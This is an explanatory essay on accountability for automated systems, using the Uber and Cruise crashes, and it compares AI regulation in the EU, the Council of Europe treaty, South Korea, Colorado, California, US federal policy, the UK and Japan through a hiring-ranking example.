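On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to take over if the automated system failed. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, reconstructed what happened.

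The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but it was not designed to account for people crossing the road outside a pedestrian crossing. It classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, it discarded its record of her earlier movements, so it could not predict that she was walking into the car's path. It detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had programmed it to wait one second before responding, to prevent needless emergency braking. It then sounded the alert, 0.2 seconds before the collision. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was in control.

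Vasquez had been looking at her phone. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and thought an attentive driver would likely have had time to react. She was therefore not simply a scapegoat, if the test is whether a competent person in the same position would have caught the error. But people are bad at monitoring a machine that almost never fails, and Uber had made this worse a few months earlier by reducing the crew from two people to one. The NTSB listed the company's weak safety procedures and poor supervision of drivers as contributing factors.

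Vasquez, the safety driver, bore almost all of the legal consequences. A prosecutor found no basis in 2019 for criminal charges against Uber, while Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. The British Act's transfer of responsibility might not have protected her, because it covers users of authorised self-driving cars, not safety drivers in tests. A company that relies on a safety driver should have to show that people can stay attentive in that job for a whole shift.

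### What Cruise left out in 2023

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran robotaxis without safety drivers in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which also hit her and stopped. The robotaxi then misclassified the collision as a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about six metres as she lay trapped underneath.

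A careful human driver would have got out to look. The car carried out a standard safety manoeuvre, which was wrong in a situation its designers had not foreseen. The EU regulation might not prevent this from happening again. After a crash, it requires the system to aim to stop the car and to perform a "minimal risk manoeuvre", which ends in the safest possible place. A designer could read that as an instruction to pull over. The car cannot return to normal driving until self-checks or an operator confirm that it is safe, but the regulation does not expressly require someone to check for people underneath first.

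Cruise's conduct afterwards damaged the company more than the crash did. Its staff knew about the dragging by the next morning but did not mention it when they met officials. They played a video of the crash, expecting officials to notice the dragging themselves. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it had not seen the part with the dragging, and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. A law firm that General Motors and Cruise hired to investigate blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, but did not find that staff had intended to deceive them.

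The federal road safety agency fined Cruise $1.5 million for incomplete crash reports. In November 2024 the company also admitted to filing a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business a month later.

In Bovens's terms, the officials could question Cruise and punish it, but at first they lacked the facts to judge its conduct because only Cruise had the recorded data. The EU regulation requires cars to record collisions and safety manoeuvres, but this helps only if investigators get the recordings promptly. An authority should therefore obtain the complete data from every serious crash directly, rather than let the company choose what to show.

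## The same principles under other countries' rules

Many governments accept principles much like those in the EU's 2019 Guidelines but turn them into duties in different ways. They can sign a treaty, which binds states. They can pass a general statute for companies in many industries, as the EU has, or a narrower law on particular decisions, such as hiring and lending. They can also leave existing regulators to apply the principles, or let companies choose whether to follow them.

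### A treaty that binds states

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, adopted its Framework Convention on AI in May 2024 and opened it to countries outside Europe. The Council of Europe (2026) describes the convention as the first legally binding international treaty meant to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

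A state that joins the treaty must ensure that the use of AI respects principles such as equality, transparency, oversight and accountability. If an AI system significantly affects someone's rights, the state must give that person enough information to contest the decision. It must also ensure that risks are assessed and reduced. The treaty does not cover national defence, and states need not apply it to national security. Each state reports to a conference of the parties, which cannot impose fines.

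The treaty applies fully to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, each state chooses between applying the treaty's principles and taking "other appropriate measures". The Dutch Treaty Database's *Kaderverdrag van de Raad van Europa over artificiële intelligentie* reproduces two declarations of this choice. The EU will apply the principles to private companies through the AI Act, so its ratification probably gives the vendor of a hiring system no new duties. Ukraine chose other measures without specifying them, so a Ukrainian job applicant can learn very little from its declaration about what protections apply.

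The Council of Europe also published an assessment method, HUDERIA, in 2024. An organisation first analyses the context to decide whether a system needs a full assessment, then consults the people it may affect, assesses the risks and draws up a plan to reduce them. It considers how serious a harm would be, how many people it would reach, whether anyone could reverse it and how likely it is. The method gives more weight to rights than a score from 1 to 25 does, but states don't have to use it.

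The treaty enters into force three to four months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. It had 21 signatories in mid-June 2026, including Canada and Japan. The EU ratified it on 15 May (Council of Europe, 2026), and the Dutch log lists no other ratification up to the end of June. The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so its ratification counts towards the five required but not towards the three that must come from members.

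### South Korea's general statute

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, is probably the closest counterpart to the EU's Act. It applies to companies that develop AI or offer products and services that use it. Its stricter duties cover *high-impact* AI, which may significantly affect people's lives, physical safety or fundamental rights in fields the Act lists, such as healthcare, energy, transport, hiring and lending.

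A company must work out whether its system is high-impact and can ask the science ministry to confirm this. If the system is high-impact, the company must tell users in advance, manage risks, arrange human supervision, keep documents and explain results as far as technically feasible. The company only has to make an effort to assess the system's effect on fundamental rights, although public bodies are supposed to favour products that have had such an assessment.

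The maximum fine is 30 million won, less than €20,000. It applies to failing to notify users, failing to appoint a local representative (for some foreign companies) and ignoring an order from the ministry. A company that neglects its risk management can therefore be fined only if it disobeys an order to comply. The government also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

The law protects job applicants less than its list of fields suggests. It defines a "user" as whoever receives the AI product, which in the hiring example is the employer. Korean civil society groups have complained that people assessed by AI get few protections. The government has also indicated that a system may fall outside the high-impact category if a human makes the final decision. The ranking system might therefore be exempt, because a recruiter draws up the shortlist. Such an exemption looks like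 a mistake, because in the experiment by Gaudeul and colleagues, a biased system changed whom professionals favoured even though they made every final choice.

### Colorado's two attempts

Colorado passed a broad law on high-risk AI in 2024 and repealed it before it took effect. The law required risk-management programmes and impact assessments and imposed a duty of reasonable care, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Its start date moved from February to 30 June 2026, according to another firm, Lowenstein Sandler. A federal court blocked its enforcement on 27 April (Scace (2026), in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*), and the governor signed a replacement on 14 May.

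The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027 about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, healthcare and essential public services. It covers a system that "materially influences" such a decision, meaning its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for example by ranking people. So the ranking system is covered even though a recruiter makes the shortlist. A general chatbot is exempt only if nobody markets or configures it for such decisions and its acceptable-use policy prohibits that use.

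The vendor must tell the employer the system's intended uses, known limitations and types of training data, and report any important update. The employer must post a notice that it uses the system. Within 30 days of an adverse decision, it must also send the applicant a plain description of the decision and the system's part in it. If one of the 300 applicants gets the job, the other 299 should each receive a description without asking. In the EU, the employer would have to explain its decision only to those who ask.

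A rejected applicant may then correct wrong personal data, such as a missing qualification, but not the score itself. She can also ask for human review. The reviewer must be trained, have the authority to change the decision, look at the primary evidence, and not default to the system's output. This defines review better than the EU's Act does, but the employer only has to provide it "to the extent commercially reasonable". If all 299 applicants asked and each review took ten minutes, the total would be about 50 hours, which many employers would call unreasonable.

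DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes that Colorado dropped the affirmative duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The new law does not require anyone to test for bias, but discrimination remains illegal under other laws. In a case under those laws, the court divides fault between the vendor and the employer, and a contract generally cannot make one of them pay for the other's discrimination. This gives the vendor a financial reason to test its product, although it may prefer not to know what a test would reveal.

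Only the state's attorney general can enforce the new duties. The attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to fix a fixable violation, unless the company acted knowingly or repeatedly. This rule expires in 2030. For the budget year 2026–27, the legislature provided $46,190 and assumed the work would need 0.4 of a full-time post, which is very little for a law that covers employers, banks and landlords across the state.

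The attorney general also has to write detailed rules before January. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* dates the first draft to 11 August and the public hearing to 26 October. The August draft specified what employers must tell rejected applicants and who is qualified to review a decision, according to Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that a revised October draft left businesses too little time. The attorney general had promised only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". Consumer groups, including the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), asked for stronger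 rules.

Final rules do not appear to have come out by early December. The Act's text does not make the January date conditional on them, though some law firms treat it as conditional. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned in May that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI might also delay the law.

### California and the federal government's own systems

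California's rules on automated decisions take effect on the same day as Colorado's but are narrower, covering only technology that replaces human decision-making (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). A human counts as involved if she knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. In the hiring example, the rules probably cover the 270 people whose applications nobody read, but not the applicant in 12th place.

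The rules apply to larger businesses and those that handle a lot of personal data. An employer must notify applicants before using the system and, on request, explain how it processed their data. It must also offer either an opt-out or an appeal to a human who can overturn the decision, unless the hiring tool assesses only people's ability to do the job and does not unlawfully discriminate. The state's privacy agency and attorney general enforce the rules. Separate California employment rules, in force since October 2025, make a company's bias testing, or its failure to test, relevant evidence in a discrimination case.

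US federal agencies follow a memorandum that the White House budget office issued in April 2025. It treats AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before use, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators, and provide human oversight and a way to appeal. They had until April 2026 to comply or stop using the system, but an agency's own chief AI officer can waive requirements. The memorandum does not cover private employers or national security systems.

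These tests give quite different answers about the ranking system.

| Rules | What makes a use high-stakes | Can a recruiter's final choice exempt the system? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU | It is on the list of high-risk uses | No |
| South Korea | It may significantly affect life, safety or rights in a listed field | Possibly |
| Colorado | The output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome | No |
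| California | The system replaces human decision-making | Yes, for applicants she properly considers |
| US federal agencies | The output is a principal basis for the decision | Only if the ranking is no longer a principal basis |

### Federal attempts to override state law

The Trump administration and many Republicans in Congress want to stop states from regulating AI separately. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI rules from a budget bill. Republicans tried again that November, according to Quinlan's *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025). In December 2025, President Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026) describes federal pressure as a likely reason for Colorado's retreat from its original act.

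In June 2026, a Republican and a Democrat in the House drafted a bill that would override state laws on AI development for three years (GovTech, *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years*, 2026). A law limited to development might remove some of a vendor's duties in Colorado but leave an employer's unchanged. The same month, the White House offered Congress new federal laws on online safety in return for blocking state AI laws (Stan, *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*, 2026). In late September, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) described Congress as unlikely to do much about AI before the November elections.

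Congress does not appear to have passed any such override by early December, so state laws still apply unless a court blocks them. States have kept legislating (ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026)). An executive order cannot override state laws on its own, but federal agencies sometimes can if Congress has given them the power. EPIC's argument that no president or agency can erase these laws, which Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State* (2026) reported on 29 November, is therefore too broad about agencies.

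### Existing regulators and voluntary frameworks

The United Kingdom set out five principles in 2023: safety, security and robustness; transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress. It asked existing regulators to apply them within their own fields, using the powers they already had, rather than putting them into a statute. In 2024, ministers announced a bill on the most powerful AI models, but the government had not introduced one by early December 2026.

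An employer in Britain is still bound by data protection and equality law. Since February 2026, it can generally make significant decisions about people without meaningful human involvement, though stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health and ethnic origin. It must tell people about these decisions and let them respond, contest the result and obtain human intervention. The woman in 140th place therefore has remedies after the decision, but the employer no longer has to qualify for a narrow exception, as it would under EU law.

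Japan's AI Promotion Act, fully in force since September 2025, mostly places duties on the government, which must draw up a national plan for AI. Companies must try to cooperate. The government can investigate cases in which AI has infringed people's rights and advise the companies involved, but the Act contains no fines. Other laws, such as the personal data law, still apply.

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, published a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. A vendor applying its four functions to the ranking system would assign responsibilities (*govern*), establish where employers use the system and whom it affects (*map*), test its accuracy and bias (*measure*), and decide which problems to fix first (*manage*). NIST does not check whether anyone follows the framework, but Texas has given it legal weight by making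 compliance a possible defence under the state's AI law.

### The applicant's position in four places

The table compares the vendor's and employer's main duties, including some from data protection law. The EU column shows the position from December 2027.

| | EU | South Korea | Colorado | UK |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Notice | Employer tells applicants | Vendor tells the employer, if the system is high-impact | Employer posts a notice before use | Employer tells applicants how it uses their data |
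| Bias testing | Vendor must test before sale | No express duty; general risk management | No duty | No general duty on private employers |
| Explanation | On request | On request, if the decision was fully automated | Within 30 days, without a request | If no human was meaningfully involved |
| Human review | Oversight during use; review on request of some automated decisions | Supervision of high-impact systems; review of some fully automated decisions | On request, if commercially reasonable | On request, if no human was meaningfully involved |
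| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of turnover under the AI Act | 30 million won under the AI Basic Act | $20,000 per violation | £17.5 million or 4% of turnover under data protection law |

Of the four, only the EU expressly requires the vendor to look for bias before sale. Colorado gives the woman in 140th place the quickest explanation, and she would receive it without asking. Britain's maximum fine is higher than the AI Act's, but it is for misuse of personal data, so an unfair ranking may not trigger it. Applicants in Britain can also claim uncapped compensation for discrimination if they can show that it happened.

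### A general statute or existing regulators

The best argument for a statute is that it makes someone look for harm before anyone is hurt. A regulator that waits for complaints will hear little about biased rankings. A duty that applies to all vendors also protects conscientious ones from competitors that save money by not testing. Some fields have no regulator to rely on. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, pointed out in 2023 that no single regulator covers recruitment and employment in the UK.

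Existing regulators know their fields. A medicines regulator understands hospital alarms better than a general AI authority would, and it can revise its guidance in months. It also doesn't have to decide what counts as AI, so it can treat a crude scoring formula and a neural network alike if they cause the same harm. General AI laws have been hard to put into effect. Colorado replaced its first law before it took effect, and the EU had to postpone its high-risk rules.

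Neither side has much evidence about outcomes. The EU's high-risk rules and the new rules in Colorado and California do not apply yet, and South Korea promised a period without fines. New York's audit law produced few published audits, but it was narrow and easy to avoid.

Britain has some evidence that existing powers can work. In 2024 its data protection regulator reported on audits of companies that supply AI recruitment tools. Some tools let recruiters filter out people with certain protected characteristics, and others guessed applicants' gender and ethnicity from their names. The regulator made almost 300 recommendations, which the companies accepted in full or in part. But the audits were voluntary, and the worst vendors are unlikely to agree to one.

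The courts have also used older law. In 2020 the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had not done enough to check whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. The judges relied on public authorities' duty to consider equality. Private employers have no equivalent duty, so a job applicant could not have won against one on the same ground.

A statutory duty to test seems the better choice for hiring, because the harm is hard to see and no specialist regulator is looking for it. The case is weaker for medical devices or aircraft, where an authority already examines the product before anyone uses it.
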